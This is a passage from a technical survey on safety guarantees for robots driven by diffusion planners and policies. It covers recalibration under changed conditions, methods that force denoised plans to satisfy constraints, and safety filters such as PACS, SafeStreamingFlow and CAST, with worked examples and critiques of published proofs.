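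The guarantee depends on an assumption about people, because β is derived from Lipschitz constants for how pedestrians react. β can also become very large. If a small difference in pedestrians' motion can grow by 10% per step, it can grow 117-fold over 50 steps. Each update needs new runs, and during each run the car follows a fixed sequence of commands without responding to the pedestrian. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) also recalibrates repeatedly and derives conditions under which the process settles. In simulations with two and three agents, its success rate improved by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

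### New conditions and retrained policies

Calibration runs from summer do not include icy roads. If the engineer can bound how much the errors change, a larger margin can restore the guarantee. Suppose at most 2% of cases may change arbitrarily and the errors in the others grow by at most 0.05 m. The margin then has to cover 97% of the old cases instead of 95%. With 199 runs, the new margin is the 194th smallest error plus 0.05 m. If 5% of cases may change arbitrarily, no finite margin is enough.

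Nobody can measure such a bound before the robot has operated in the new conditions. Rahaman and colleagues try to keep the unexplained change small by assuming that conditions depend on something the robot can observe, such as traffic density or visibility. They train a diffusion model to generate pedestrian behaviour for each value of that observation. The robot calibrates its margin on synthetic runs for the current value and enlarges it to allow for the difference between the model and reality, so the guarantee still depends on a bound on that difference. Adaptive conformal prediction needs no such bound because it widens the margin after each miss and narrows it otherwise, but, as Rahaman and colleagues point out, this guarantees only an average over time. A miss rate of 5% over 1,000 steps allows 50 misses in a row during one snowstorm.

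Retraining invalidates earlier test runs, as a change in the weather does, because the new policy visits different states. The 2,995 clean runs then have to start again. The test also becomes weaker when it is repeated on several versions. If an engineer tests 20 versions that each fail once in 1,000 runs on average, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, each version needs 5,989 clean runs, twice as many. Using the same data twice in one proof causes similar errors. Wu and colleagues found that an earlier PAC theorem's guarantee was invalid because its proof used the same samples in two layers of the argument.

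### One-step bounds read as whole-run bounds

A certificate of 95% safety at the next step does not guarantee that 95% of runs are safe, because the risks at each step accumulate over a run. Wu and colleagues suggest applying their guarantee anew at each step, but they acknowledge that this does not make every trajectory safe. They also measure the share of good states by volume, not by how likely the robot is to be in them, so the excluded 5% could lie along the wall, where every run to the charging dock ends.

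The reachable sets of Huang and colleagues have a milder form of this problem. The oscillator has 300 time steps with a miss rate of up to 0.1% each, so as many as 30% of runs could leave the predicted sets at some point. Dividing the 0.1% by 300 would fix this, but calibration would then take at least 2.2 million runs. Calibration needs far fewer runs if it treats each run as one sample, as conformal prediction does, and records only the run's highest error. With 2,995 runs, the largest of these errors gives a threshold that fewer than 1 in 1,000 new runs exceed, with 95% confidence. The resulting sets are looser, because the largest error at any time step in any run sets the threshold for every time step.

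## Forcing a diffusion model's output to satisfy constraints

A diffusion planner's overall failure rate in test runs doesn't show whether its next plan will lead through an obstacle. The robot doesn't move until denoising is complete, so a program can change the intermediate plan after any step to make it satisfy a constraint. The constraint takes the form h ≥ 0, where h is the plan's margin, such as its clearance from an obstacle minus 1 m.

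### Why guidance only shifts probabilities

Guidance adds the gradient of a reward, times a weight w, to each denoising step, which pushes the sample toward higher reward. The reward can be a formula or the output of a classifier, a second network that estimates how likely a sample is to have a desired property. Guidance requires no retraining, so one planner can be used for many tasks.

Suppose the clearance x between planned paths and an obstacle follows a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 1.2 m and a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and the rule demands at least 1 m. Ideal guidance with the reward x multiplies the probability density by e^(wx), apart from a constant. For a Gaussian, this moves the mean by 0.2² × w metres and leaves the spread unchanged:

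| Weight w | Mean clearance | Plans that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 m | 16% |
| 5 | 1.4 m | 2.3% |
| 10 | 1.6 m | 0.13% |
| 20 | 2.0 m | 0.00003% |

The last column never reaches zero because a finite reward multiplies each plan's density by a positive number, so every plan that was possible before remains possible. The reward also shifts plans that were already safe. At a weight of 20, the robot stays 2 m away on average, which could prevent it from using most doorways.

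Actual samplers only approximate this ideal. Xiao and colleagues tested guidance on Diffuser in a simulated maze with two added obstacles that the training data ignored, an ellipse and a shape closer to a rectangle. For the ellipse, the margin is

h = ((x − x₀)/p)² + ((y − y₀)/q)² − 1,

where (x₀, y₀) is the centre and p and q are the half-widths. It is −1 at the centre and 0 on the border. Over 100 runs, the lowest margin without guidance was −0.983, so at least one path went almost through the centre. Guidance pushed waypoints outwards whenever they were inside an obstacle, but the lowest margin was still −0.789. For the other obstacle it even fell slightly, from −0.894 to −0.979. The score, a normalised reward for time spent near the goal, dropped from 1.598 to 0.384. For a simulated walking robot under a low roof, guidance reduced the worst violation from 9.375 to 0.575 but did not remove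 it.

A reward can also require something the model never learned to produce. Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* that guidance may then push samples until they no longer resemble the training data, and they satisfy the condition only by coincidence.

### Projection during denoising

Projection replaces a sampled plan that violates a constraint with the closest plan that satisfies it. If projection is the last step, the final plan satisfies the constraint, provided that such a plan exists and the optimiser finds one. Joint limits are easy to enforce by clipping each angle to its range. Obstacle avoidance is harder because the plans that avoid an obstacle form a non-convex set, so an optimiser that searches locally can fail to find one even when one exists.

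A correct projection can still leave a plan unusable. Suppose a path runs straight through the centre of a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m, with a waypoint every 0.1 m. Projection moves each waypoint inside the obstacle to the nearest point on the border. Waypoints before the centre move to where the path enters the obstacle, and those after it to where the path leaves. Every waypoint now satisfies the constraint, but two consecutive ones are 1 m apart with the obstacle between them.

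Methods differ mainly in when they project, according to the survey in *HardFlow* (Li, Alim and Azizan, 2025). Projecting only the finished plan is simplest, but earlier work cited there found that this can move plans far from the training data. Other methods project after every denoising step so that later steps can smooth the result. However, early samples are mostly noise, and enforcing a strict rule on them excludes plans that ordinary denoising would have made safe later. Some methods therefore project only in the last steps or tighten the rule gradually. One can interpret projection at every step as a search for the most probable permitted plan, but *HardFlow* notes that this interpretation requires a particular schedule of noise and step sizes, which many samplers don't use.

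The timing of the projections affects the plan's quality, but only the final projection guarantees that the plan satisfies the constraints. If another denoising step follows that projection, the plan can violate them again.

### SafeDiffuser: barrier conditions along denoising time

SafeDiffuser, the method by Xiao and colleagues, treats each waypoint as a small vehicle that moves as denoising proceeds. Its velocity ν is the change that the next denoising step would make, divided by the step length. A quadratic program changes this velocity as little as possible so that

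∇h · ν ≥ −κ(h − m),

where κ sets how fast the margin must recover and m is a small positive target. This is the condition for a control barrier function, with denoising time in place of physical time. The imaginary vehicle has no motor limits, so for a single obstacle the program has a solution wherever the gradient of h is not zero.

Most waypoints start in the wrong place because the first sample is pure noise. If h is below m, the condition makes the gap m − h shrink at least as fast as e^(−κs), where s is the denoising time that has passed. After N steps of unit length,

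h ≥ m − (m − h_start)e^(−κN).

With κ = 1 and m = 0.01, the values used in the maze, a waypoint that starts at the centre of the ellipse has a guaranteed margin of 0.01 − 1.01 × e⁻⁵ = 0.003 after five steps. After four steps the guaranteed margin is still negative, although three steps were enough in the experiments.

Xiao and colleagues describe three variants:

- The robust-safe variant applies the condition above from the first step to the last.
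- The relaxed-safe variant adds a slack variable that allows violations at a cost. In the maze, its weight is 100 until the last ten steps and zero from then on, which makes the condition strict.
- The time-varying-safe variant lets the obstacle grow. It replaces the 1 in the formula for h with a number that rises from almost 0 to almost 1 during the last few steps.

Relaxed and growing obstacles are meant to prevent trapped waypoints. Xiao and colleagues call a waypoint trapped if it sits exactly on an obstacle's border and the previous waypoint is more than a set distance away, as in the projection example. Under the robust-safe variant, a waypoint that leaves an obstacle early on the wrong side cannot cross back through it, even if the rest of the path settles on the other side.

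The ranges in the table cover two ways of solving the quadratic program: a general solver and a formula that uses only the two most critical rules at each waypoint. The trap rate is the share of runs with at least one trapped waypoint.

| Method | Lowest margin, ellipse | Lowest margin, other obstacle | Score | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | −0.983 | −0.894 | 1.598 | not reported |
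| Robust-safe | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.519 to 1.536 | 100% |
| Relaxed-safe | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.544 to 1.557 | 36 to 46% |
| Time-varying-safe | 0.003 | 0.003 | 1.543 to 1.588 | 47 to 48% |
| Relaxed-safe, applied in the last 10 steps only | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.527 | 39% |

All variants kept every path outside the obstacles with almost no loss in score, given that the scores of individual runs vary by about 0.2 to 0.35. A margin of 0.010 means the closest waypoint was outside the ellipse by about 0.5% of the ellipse's half-width. The paper lists the relaxed-safe and time-varying-safe variants as free of traps, but more than a third of their runs contained one, and 16 to 21% contained at least two when the condition applied at every step.

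Satisfying the rule does not ensure that a plan is useful, either. An earlier method by some of the same researchers builds barrier conditions into a different kind of network. It avoided both obstacles but scored −0.025.

Computing time depends heavily on the solver. The general solver raised the time per denoising step from 0.006 to about 0.106 seconds, so a plan with 256 steps took 27 seconds. The formula needed 0.007 seconds per step, or 1.8 seconds for the whole plan. Xiao and colleagues still list as a limitation that diffusion models are too slow for real robots.

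The paper's theorems guarantee h ≥ 0 at every waypoint if h is known and differentiable and denoising is continuous. The program, however, denoises in finite steps, and the paper specifies only that they be "small enough". For an elliptical obstacle, a finite step errs on the safe side because h curves upwards, so a straight-line estimate of it is too low. For a rule that keeps the robot inside a round area, the estimate is too high, so a step can end outside.

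The time-varying-safe variant has a further gap because, in the published settings, the growing number ends at 1/(1 + e⁻⁵) = 0.993 instead of 1. The theorem therefore covers an ellipse about 0.3% narrower than the real one, although the measured margins were still positive.

### A tube that tightens

Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, give a proof for finite steps. They add a slack r to the margin, large enough at the start to make h + r non-negative for the initial noise. The slack then shrinks to zero on a fixed schedule. At each step, h + r must satisfy the discrete-time barrier condition

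(h + r)_next ≥ (1 − γ)(h + r)_now, with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

The samples that satisfy h + r ≥ 0 form a tube that narrows during denoising to the set of permitted plans. A sample that starts inside the tube stays inside, by the same induction as for a filtered robot. Since r is zero after the last step, the final sample satisfies h ≥ 0 and is a permitted plan. The permitted plans don't have to form a convex set.

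Take a plan that consists of a single number x, with the rule x ≥ 1, and suppose the initial noise is −2. Then h = x − 1 = −3, and the slack has to start at 3. If it falls to 2, 1 and 0 over three steps, the lower limits for x are −2, −1, 0 and 1. With γ = 1, the sampler only has to stay at or above the current limit:

| Step | Lower limit | Proposed move, including noise | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
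| 1 | −1 | 0.8 | −1.2 | lifted to −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | accepted |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | lifted to 1 |

With γ = 0.5, the last result changes. The sample is 0.4 above the limit after step 2, so it must be at least 0.2 above the limit after step 3, and the program raises it to 1.2.

The proof depends on drawing the random noise before computing the correction. Suppose the first move of 0.8 consists of 1.1 from the network and −0.3 from noise. A program that computes its correction before drawing the noise calculates that the sample will reach −0.9. This is above the limit of −1, so the program does nothing, and the noise then takes the sample to −1.2, outside the tube. No fixed safety margin would prevent this in every case, because Gaussian noise is unbounded. If the program draws the noise first, it can calculate exactly where the sample will land and correct it. The theorem therefore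 guarantees that the finished sample satisfies the constraints for every possible sequence of noise values. A robot's controller can't correct for a gust of wind in the same way, because the gust arrives after the motor command.

#### The quadratic program and its approximation

The sampler has to find the smallest correction u that satisfies the condition. This problem is nonlinear for most functions h, so Gadginmath and colleagues replace h with a linear approximation at the current sample. This gives a quadratic program with one linear constraint, a·u ≤ c, where a is the gradient of h times the step length and c contains the terms that do not depend on u. The solution is u = 0 if c ≥ 0 and u = (c/‖a‖²)a otherwise.

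The theorem covers the program as it runs when the rule is x ≥ 1, because the estimate is then exact, but not when the rule is curved. For example, let h = 1 − x², so that the rule h ≥ 0 keeps x between −1 and 1. If the sample is at 2 when the slack drops from 3 to 0 in one step, h is −3 and its slope is −4, so the estimate gives a move of −0.75. The sample lands at 1.25, where h is −0.56 and the rule is still violated. Smaller steps reduce the error. From 1.1, with a slack of 0.21, the same calculation ends at 1.005.

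Gadginmath and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bound on how these errors add up. In an image task with a tolerance of 0.005, the largest error in a single step was between 5.8 and 22.7, depending on the schedule for the slack. The lowest value came from a schedule that removes most of the slack early, while the sample is still noisy. In their three main sets of experiments, which applied each rule directly to the numbers being denoised, every finished sample satisfied its rule. An engineer can still check each finished plan by evaluating h on it once, and the robot can use a backup plan if the check fails.

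The paper also bounds how much the corrections change the distribution of samples. The bound sums ‖u‖²/g² over all steps, where g is the noise level, so the same correction adds 100 times as much at a noise level of 0.1 as at 1, which favors correcting early. But the proof wrongly assumes that the program chooses each correction before drawing the noise. In the example with γ = 1, whenever the final proposal is below 1, the correction moves it to exactly 1, a value the original sampler has zero probability of producing. This makes the KL divergence, which the theorem uses to measure the change, infinite, so a finite bound can't be right. The safety theorem doesn't depend on this bound.

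#### Results on a robot task, and rules without a formula

Gadginmath and colleagues added a correction to an existing diffusion policy that pushes a T-shaped block with a simulated robot arm. The correction limits how sharply the arm's planned path can bend, averaged over each action chunk. Over 100 episodes, the original policy exceeded the limit an average of 14 times per episode, and the corrected policy never exceeded it. Both had a mean reward of 0.92. The correction increased the computing time per chunk from 47 to 63 milliseconds.

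The method depends on a formula that expresses the rule correctly. When Gadginmath and colleagues used neural-network classifiers as h, the classifiers sometimes rated unsafe samples as clearly safe, so the program did not correct them. They also tested a model that denoises a compressed vector, which a decoder network turns into an image. The images did not satisfy the rule precisely. They attribute this to the decoder, which can produce similar images from different vectors. But a decoded image satisfies the rule by definition if h is non-negative for it. The straight-line estimate is a more likely cause, since it can be poor for a function that contains a deep network.

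### HardFlow: constraints on the final output only

The robot never executes the intermediate samples, so HardFlow lets them violate the constraints. Li and colleagues developed it for flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which a network outputs a velocity that carries the sample from noise to data without adding fresh noise. It also suits diffusion models with a deterministic sampler.

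In the ideal version, an optimiser chooses all corrections together. It keeps their total size small and requires h ≥ 0 only at the end. A plan with 200 numbers and 100 steps would give this problem 40,200 unknowns, linked by 100 passes through the network. HardFlow solves a small problem at each step instead:

1. It takes the next step without any correction.
2. From there, it estimates the finished plan and the original noise, which the network's velocity determines.
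3. It finds a permitted plan close to the estimated one. The engineer can add a cost, such as energy use, to this search.
4. It mixes the permitted plan with the estimated noise in the proportions that belong to the current step.

Suppose again that the rule is x ≥ 1. Halfway through sampling, the sample is −0.7, an equal mixture of an estimated plan of 0.6 and noise of −2. HardFlow replaces 0.6 with 1 and mixes again, which gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5. This value breaks the rule, but it is a half-noisy version of a permitted plan. Projection at every step would have moved the sample to 1, which the network would treat as a half-noisy version of some other plan.

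In the last step the proportion of noise is zero, so the output is the permitted plan from step 3 and therefore satisfies the rule. Li and colleagues' guarantee assumes that at least one permitted plan exists. The optimiser must also find one, which is not certain for a non-convex rule. Without an added cost term, the last step is the same as projecting the finished plan, so HardFlow's guarantee is no stronger than projection's. Its advantage is that the earlier steps steer the sample towards a permitted plan, so the final change can be small.

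HardFlow's estimates in step 2 are inexact, and the method ignores corrections that later steps will make. These errors may make the plan less natural than the ideal one or make it score worse on the objective, but they don't affect whether the output of the last step satisfies the rule. Gadginmath and colleagues nonetheless describe HardFlow's guarantee as valid only up to an approximation error.

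### Certified guidance: choosing the starting noise

Certified guidance, a method by Giacomarra and colleagues, restricts the sampler's starting noise and leaves every denoising step unchanged. If the sampler is deterministic, the starting noise z fixes the whole plan, so a neural network verifier can try to prove that every z in a box leads to a plan that satisfies the constraint. The method follows gradients to promising starting points and enlarges a box around each one for as long as the proof succeeds. It then draws noise only from the proven boxes.

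The rules are formulas in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about behaviour over time, such as "always stay at least 1 m from the obstacle, and at some point in the next 10 seconds reach the dock". Barrier conditions cover only the requirement to stay away from the obstacle.

Giacomarra and colleagues prove that the model satisfies the formula with probability 1 when its noise is restricted to the proven boxes. The restriction also preserves the relative likelihood of any two noise values inside the boxes. Drawing the noise takes little computation. For example, suppose there is a single noise variable and the boxes run from 0.5 to 1 and from −2 to −1. A standard Gaussian puts 15.0% of its probability in the first box and 13.6% in the second. The program therefore picks the first box in 52% of cases and the second in 48%, then draws from the part of the Gaussian inside the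 chosen box.

The proof requires a verifier that never accepts a false claim and a network small enough for the verifier to analyse. Larger models still face the obstacles described in "Proving safety of the trained network itself". The paper reports successful tests on four planning tasks, with diffusion models and another type of generative model. The boxes are valid for only one observation, such as one starting position, so a robot that replans needs a new search each time the observation changes.

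Drawing noise only from boxes proven to yield plans that satisfy the formula can discard most of what the model learned. For an action chunk with 16 noise variables, a box from −0.5 to 0.5 in each variable contains 0.383¹⁶ of the probability, or about 0.00002%. If the verifier can't prove anything about the other boxes, the robot loses all the plans they would have produced, including safe ones. A simpler alternative is to draw ordinary plans, check each against the formula and use the first that passes. This also rules out every plan that breaks the formula, but keeps all the safe ones. If 5% of plans pass, it takes 20 attempts on average, and no fixed number of attempts is certain to be enough, whereas drawing from a proven box always succeeds on the first attempt.

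### TDP-SafeMAP: searching without gradients

The methods described so far apply constraints directly to the model's outputs. If the outputs are motor commands and the constraint concerns positions, applying it requires knowing how the plant turns commands into positions. *Safe Planning for Black-Box Systems via MAP Inference with Truncated Diffusion Priors* (Liu, Sun and Zhang, 2026) proposes TDP-SafeMAP for plants without known equations. The method treats the plant as a black box that can only be run forwards, taking a sequence of commands and returning a sequence of states.

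The method uses the diffusion model only to choose a type of motion, such as passing an obstacle on the left. It stops denoising soon after the sample's type of motion is settled and describes the likely command sequences by a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. It finds this point from the ratio between the largest and smallest variance in the Gaussian, which falls as the options narrow. The ratio depends only on the training data and the noise schedule, so the engineer can compute the stopping point in advance. The method then replaces the full list of commands with a smooth curve that has a few control points B, which leaves fewer values to search over.

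The search minimises

τJ(B) + ½(B − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(B − μ),

where J adds up penalties for unsafe motion, rough or costly control and missing the goal, and τ sets their weight against the learned motion. The safety penalty grows with the square of any shortfall in the discrete-time barrier condition. An algorithm called CMA-ES draws a group of candidates from a Gaussian, runs each of them through the plant model, and moves and reshapes the Gaussian towards the best ones. It repeats this until the result is good enough, and it never needs a derivative.

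A penalty does not guarantee that the output obeys a rule, even if the search finds the exact minimum. Suppose the rule is x ≥ 1, the learned motion puts x at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the penalty is 1,000 times the square of the shortfall. For x below 1, the search then minimises 1,000(1 − x)² + 50(x − 0.5)², and the minimum is at x = 0.976. Raising the weight to 100,000 moves the minimum to 0.99975, which still breaks the rule. If the engineer instead keeps the weight at 1,000 and penalises values below 1.03, the minimum is at 1.005, which satisfies the rule. Liu and colleagues use a smoothed version of the penalty, which changes these numbers but still trades safety against the learned motion.

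Their safety result is therefore conditional. They bound the errors from the Gaussian approximation and from stopping the search early, and derive a sufficient condition under which the approximate solution still satisfies the barrier condition. Since the program simulates every candidate, it can also check whether the final one satisfies the barrier condition at each step and reject it if it doesn't. In practice the black box will be a simulator, because nobody can test many unsafe candidates on a real robot. Both the condition and the check therefore apply to the simulator, and to the real machine only if the simulator is conformant.

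### Plans that the machine cannot follow

Suppose the braking robot is 0.6 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s. A diffusion planner proposes distances to the wall of 0.45, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.30 m for the next four steps of 0.1 seconds. Every waypoint is at least 0.3 m from the wall, so the plan passes any test of d ≥ 0, and SafeDiffuser, HardFlow and projection would all leave it unchanged. To follow the plan, the robot would have to slow by 0.5 m/s in every step, a deceleration of 5 m/s². Its brakes guarantee only 1.6 m/s², and at that deceleration the robot hits the wall at 1.44 m/s.

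The theorems about SafeDiffuser and the tightening tube concern how a sample moves during denoising. Xiao and colleagues state that their conditions apply to the denoising dynamics, not the robot's, and that a separate controller has to ensure safety between waypoints. Gadginmath and colleagues avoid this problem in their robot task by constraining only the commands, but they note that collision avoidance would require a model of the robot's dynamics. When certified guidance generates a trajectory of predicted states, its guarantee likewise covers the prediction and not the robot's actual motion. Liu and colleagues plan sequences of commands rather than states because a generated sequence of states may be one that no permitted commands can produce.

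An engineer can add the plant's equations to the constraints, because HardFlow accepts an equation as a pair of inequalities. This lets HardFlow require each planned state to follow from the previous state and a permitted command. The guarantee then depends on the accuracy of the plant model, and a single planned path can't represent every disturbance. Planning must also start while some plan can still satisfy the constraints. At 0.6 m from the wall and 2 m/s, no plan satisfies both the braking limit and d ≥ 0, so HardFlow's guarantee no longer applies.

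## Keeping a robot safe and able to finish its task under a diffusion policy

A safety filter can keep a robot away from every obstacle and still prevent it from finishing its task. A diffusion policy trained by imitation produces sensible actions only in situations similar to its demonstrations. For example, suppose every demonstration carries a cup to a shelf with the arm within 5 cm of the same path. A person reaches across, and the filter pushes the arm 20 cm to the side. When the person leaves, the cameras show a view that appears in no demonstration, and the policy may move the arm erratically from there. If an obstacle stays in the way, the robot can stall because the policy keeps outputting the same forward motion and the filter cancels it each time.

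The effect of filtering on task success varies widely. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) added a filter based on control barrier functions to a simulated robot arm, and the arm's average success rate fell from 70% to 4%. In *Certify, Then Select*, Moroncelli and Roveda (2026) tested a policy on one of the same tasks, placing a can in a bin. It succeeded in 56% of episodes with no added safety rule and in 61% when a filter made it avoid a moving obstacle. The two results are not directly comparable because the policies, obstacles and filters differed. Moroncelli and Roveda's explanation is that a small correction leaves the policy about as good as it was, while a large one puts the robot in situations for which the policy has no data. On a simulated quadrotor, their filter kept every flight out of a no-fly zone but crashed the vehicle in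 56% of flights. They did not count the crashes as safety violations because the safety rule covered only the zone.

### Braking along the policy's own path

Römer and colleagues' method, path-consistent safety filtering (PACS), slows or stops the robot but never moves it off the path that the policy chose. It works as follows:

1. The program adds up the joint movements in an action chunk, which gives a list of waypoints.
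2. It computes the fastest motion through all the waypoints that respects the joints' limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).
3. Up to a thousand times a second, it takes the next short piece of this motion and appends a braking manoeuvre that stops the robot on the same path.
4. It computes all the space that the robot could occupy during this combined motion, and all the space that a person nearby could occupy in the same time.
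5. If the two don't overlap, the robot executes the next piece. Otherwise it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

The proof uses the same induction as the earlier one for simulated backup manoeuvres, with a stationary robot as the small invariant set. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer et al., 2024) describes the underlying framework and gives 1.6 m/s as an example limit on how fast any part of a person's body moves. Suppose the robot's gripper moves at 0.5 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². It stops in 0.1 seconds, after travelling 2.5 cm, and in that time a hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers 16 cm. The robot must therefore start braking when the hand is 18.5 cm away. A sensor delay of 0.05 seconds adds another 8 cm.

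When a task requires contact, PACS allows the robot to touch a person if its kinetic energy is below an injury threshold, which depends on the body part and on whether the robot could clamp it against something. Römer and colleagues used 0.265 joules for a human hand that can move away, 0.014 joules for one that can't, and 0.001 joules for a fork near the face. If 4 kg of the robot's mass acts on the contact, these limits correspond to speeds of 0.36, 0.08 and 0.02 m/s.

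Slowing down must not itself put the robot in an unfamiliar situation. On the real robot, the policies therefore received camera images and joint angles but no speeds. In simulation, the policy received positions from the last two time steps, from which a network could infer the speed.

The simulated tasks come from robomimic, a set of benchmarks for robot arms: lifting a cube, placing the can, and fitting a square nut onto a peg. Römer and colleagues added a moving ball that the arm had to avoid. The table gives success rates over 100 runs per task:

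| Filter | Contact allowed | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| Control barrier function | no | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| PACS | no | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| PACS | at low energy | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

The paper's reported gain of "up to 68%" is the percentage-point difference between PACS's 72% success rate and the barrier function's 4%. This comparison slightly favours PACS, which was allowed some contact while the barrier function had to prevent all of it. When both had to prevent all contact, the gap was 65 points. Much of PACS's success depends on planning one smooth motion through the whole chunk of actions. A version that handled the actions one at a time averaged only 41% when contact was forbidden and 44% when it was allowed.

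Römer and colleagues tested three tasks on a real arm, with 30 runs per policy. The robot took blocks from a moving hand, put a fork into the mouth of a printed face, and sorted red blocks while a person took green ones from the same table. Average success was 80% with PACS and 79% without it. Every unfiltered run broke the safety rule, and no run with PACS did. On the sorting task, PACS succeeded in 24 of 30 runs and the barrier function in 13.

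Römer and colleagues are right to call these guarantees formal, but the guarantees are limited. The proof assumes bounds on the errors in measured positions, on the sensor delay, on how far the robot strays from its planned motion, and on the speed and acceleration of people and objects. A hand that moves faster than the limit can reach the robot before it has stopped. The guarantee is also one of passive safety, so a person may still walk into a stationary robot. Thumm and colleagues' energy limits cover only the first half second of a contact. After that, a separate reaction, such as the arm pulling back, has to limit the clamping force. The proof does not cover task success, and the 80% figure is only a measurement.

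PACS also works best when the obstacle goes away. If someone leaves a box on the robot's path, the robot brakes in front of it and stays there. Römer and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

### Sampling in step with the robot's motion

*Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (Jang, Ancha and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a robot breaks a rule that its plan obeys. The torso of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, had to stay below 1.5 m. SafeDiffuser and two similar planners based on flow matching always produced plans that obeyed this limit, but the robot broke it in 60 to 99% of runs when executing them.

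Their own planner, SafeStreamingFlow, removes the separation between sampling time and physical time. In ordinary flow matching, the robot waits while the network generates a whole plan. Here the network's velocity describes how the robot's own state should change at this moment. From the measured state xₖ, the network F computes a target for the next step,

xₖ + Δt × F(xₖ, kΔt),

given the start and the goal. A simple tracking controller turns the target into a command, and a filter changes the command as little as possible to satisfy a barrier condition. The robot executes it, and the cycle starts again from the new measurement.

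The filter solves one optimisation problem per executed step. SafeDiffuser, an older method, has to solve one per time step at every sampling step, which is 98,304 for a plan with 384 time steps and 256 sampling steps. The measured time for solving these problems was 9.1 seconds with SafeDiffuser and 1.7 seconds with the filter. The time fell by a smaller factor than the number of problems because SafeDiffuser solves many of them in parallel.

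Jang and colleagues also had to keep the network from learning a shortcut during training. A network that receives the robot's speed can predict the next position almost perfectly by adding speed times Δt to the current position, without using the goal. On the largest of three mazes, such a network reached the goal in 5.8% of runs, compared with 89.7% when the part that predicts positions did not receive the speed.

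With the filter on, Hopper never broke the height limit in 100 runs, and its score fell from 57.4 to 51.4. Each action took 7.3 milliseconds to compute, compared with about a second for SafeDiffuser. On the largest maze, 88% of runs reached the goal without a violation, against 13% for SafeDiffuser.

The advantage depends on feeding measurements back. In a racing simulator, Jang and colleagues computed the whole plan in advance. On one track the plans passed 6 to 12 cm outside an obstacle, but the car strayed from them by about 17 cm and broke the rule in 20% of runs.

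The safety theorem shows that the robot stays safe as long as every optimisation problem has a solution, but Jang and colleagues do not prove that one always exists. A command changes the robot's speed first and its position one step later, so the filter applies the barrier condition twice, once to the margin h and once to how fast h may shrink. For example, suppose the braking robot uses h = d, steps of 0.1 seconds and a rule that h may shrink by at most 15% per step. At 1.34 m from the wall, it may drive at 2 m/s. One step later it is at 1.14 m and may drive at only about 1.7 m/s, which would take braking of 3 m/s². Its brakes guarantee only 1.6 m/s², so the filter may find no permitted command, although full braking would still stop the robot in time. On the largest maze, the solver failed at about one step in 800, and a few runs broke the rule.

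SafeStreamingFlow removes the mismatch between the planned and executed motion, but it doesn't give the network data about unfamiliar states. This hardly mattered in the mazes. In the largest one, the planner reached the goal in 91% of runs without the filter and 88% with it, so the filter's edits seem to have kept the robot in familiar states. Jang and colleagues note that their method needs richer demonstrations than ordinary flow matching, and they tested it only in simulation.

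### Drawing several chunks and choosing a safe one

Moroncelli and Roveda's method, CAST (Certified Action Selection at Test time), uses the randomness of a diffusion policy to avoid most corrections. It is a new preprint, from November 2026, with tests only in simulation. The policy stays frozen, meaning that nobody retrains it, while a new rule arrives at run time, such as a zone to keep out of or a limit on motor effort. At each decision, CAST does the following:

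1. It draws N chunks from the policy, each from fresh noise. N is usually 8.
2. It predicts where each chunk would take the robot, forecasts where the obstacle will be, and certifies the chunks that keep enough distance.
3. A critic, the average of five small networks, estimates how likely the policy is to complete its task after each certified chunk. The robot executes the best one.
4. If no chunk passes, CAST falls back on an ordinary filter, which corrects a chunk, or on a backup manoeuvre.

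The certificate requires, at every step of the chunk and of a backup manoeuvre after it,

h − δ − q − r ≥ 0,

where h is the predicted distance to the obstacle. The margin δ covers the error in the robot's predicted position and q the error in the obstacle's. The last term, r, is the share of the current distance that the discrete-time barrier condition tells the robot to keep. Suppose r is zero, δ is 2 cm and q is 3 cm. A chunk with predicted distances of 9, 7, 6 and 8 cm passes with 1 cm to spare, and one that comes within 4 cm fails.

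### What the certificate proves

If the robot is at most δ from its predicted position and the obstacle is at most q from its forecast position, the true distance between them is at most δ + q smaller than the predicted distance. Every certified chunk therefore satisfies the rule when the robot executes it. Errors in the critic, however large, don't affect this because the critic only ranks chunks that are already certified.

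For a whole episode, Moroncelli and Roveda prove that

probability of a violation ≤ ε + P(B).

The first term, ε, is the miss rate permitted in conformal prediction, which sets q from the largest forecast error in each of many past episodes. This rate holds only if the obstacle does not react to the robot.

Nobody has calibrated the second term, the probability of B. B is the event that the robot's position error uses up all the distance left by the obstacle's margin. This happened in 12% of 200 episodes of the can task with ε = 5%. With that estimate, the formula gives a bound of 17%, although no episode ended in a collision. A less accurate model of the robot can also lead it into forbidden zones. In tests with a unicycle, a simple model of a wheeled robot, CAST never entered a forbidden zone when it had the exact dynamics. When commands had only 70% of their modelled effect, the worst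 of three policies entered the zone in 38% of episodes.

The bound also gives no useful guarantee for corrected chunks that fail the certificate. On the nut-and-peg task, CAST broke the rule only in episodes that included an uncertified fallback chunk, and in none of the 554 episodes with only certified chunks. With a pedestrian crossing the robot's path, replacing the corrections with the braking manoeuvre already certified for the previous chunk raised CAST's success from 60% to 81%. Contacts rose from 0.7% to 1.3% of episodes, but those with the braking manoeuvre all happened after the robot had stopped, so the manoeuvre again provided passive safety.

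On the can task, most certificates didn't include a backup manoeuvre. They covered only the chunk's four steps, or a fifth of a second, and didn't prove that the robot could still avoid the obstacle afterwards.

### Why a projected action can be foreign to the policy

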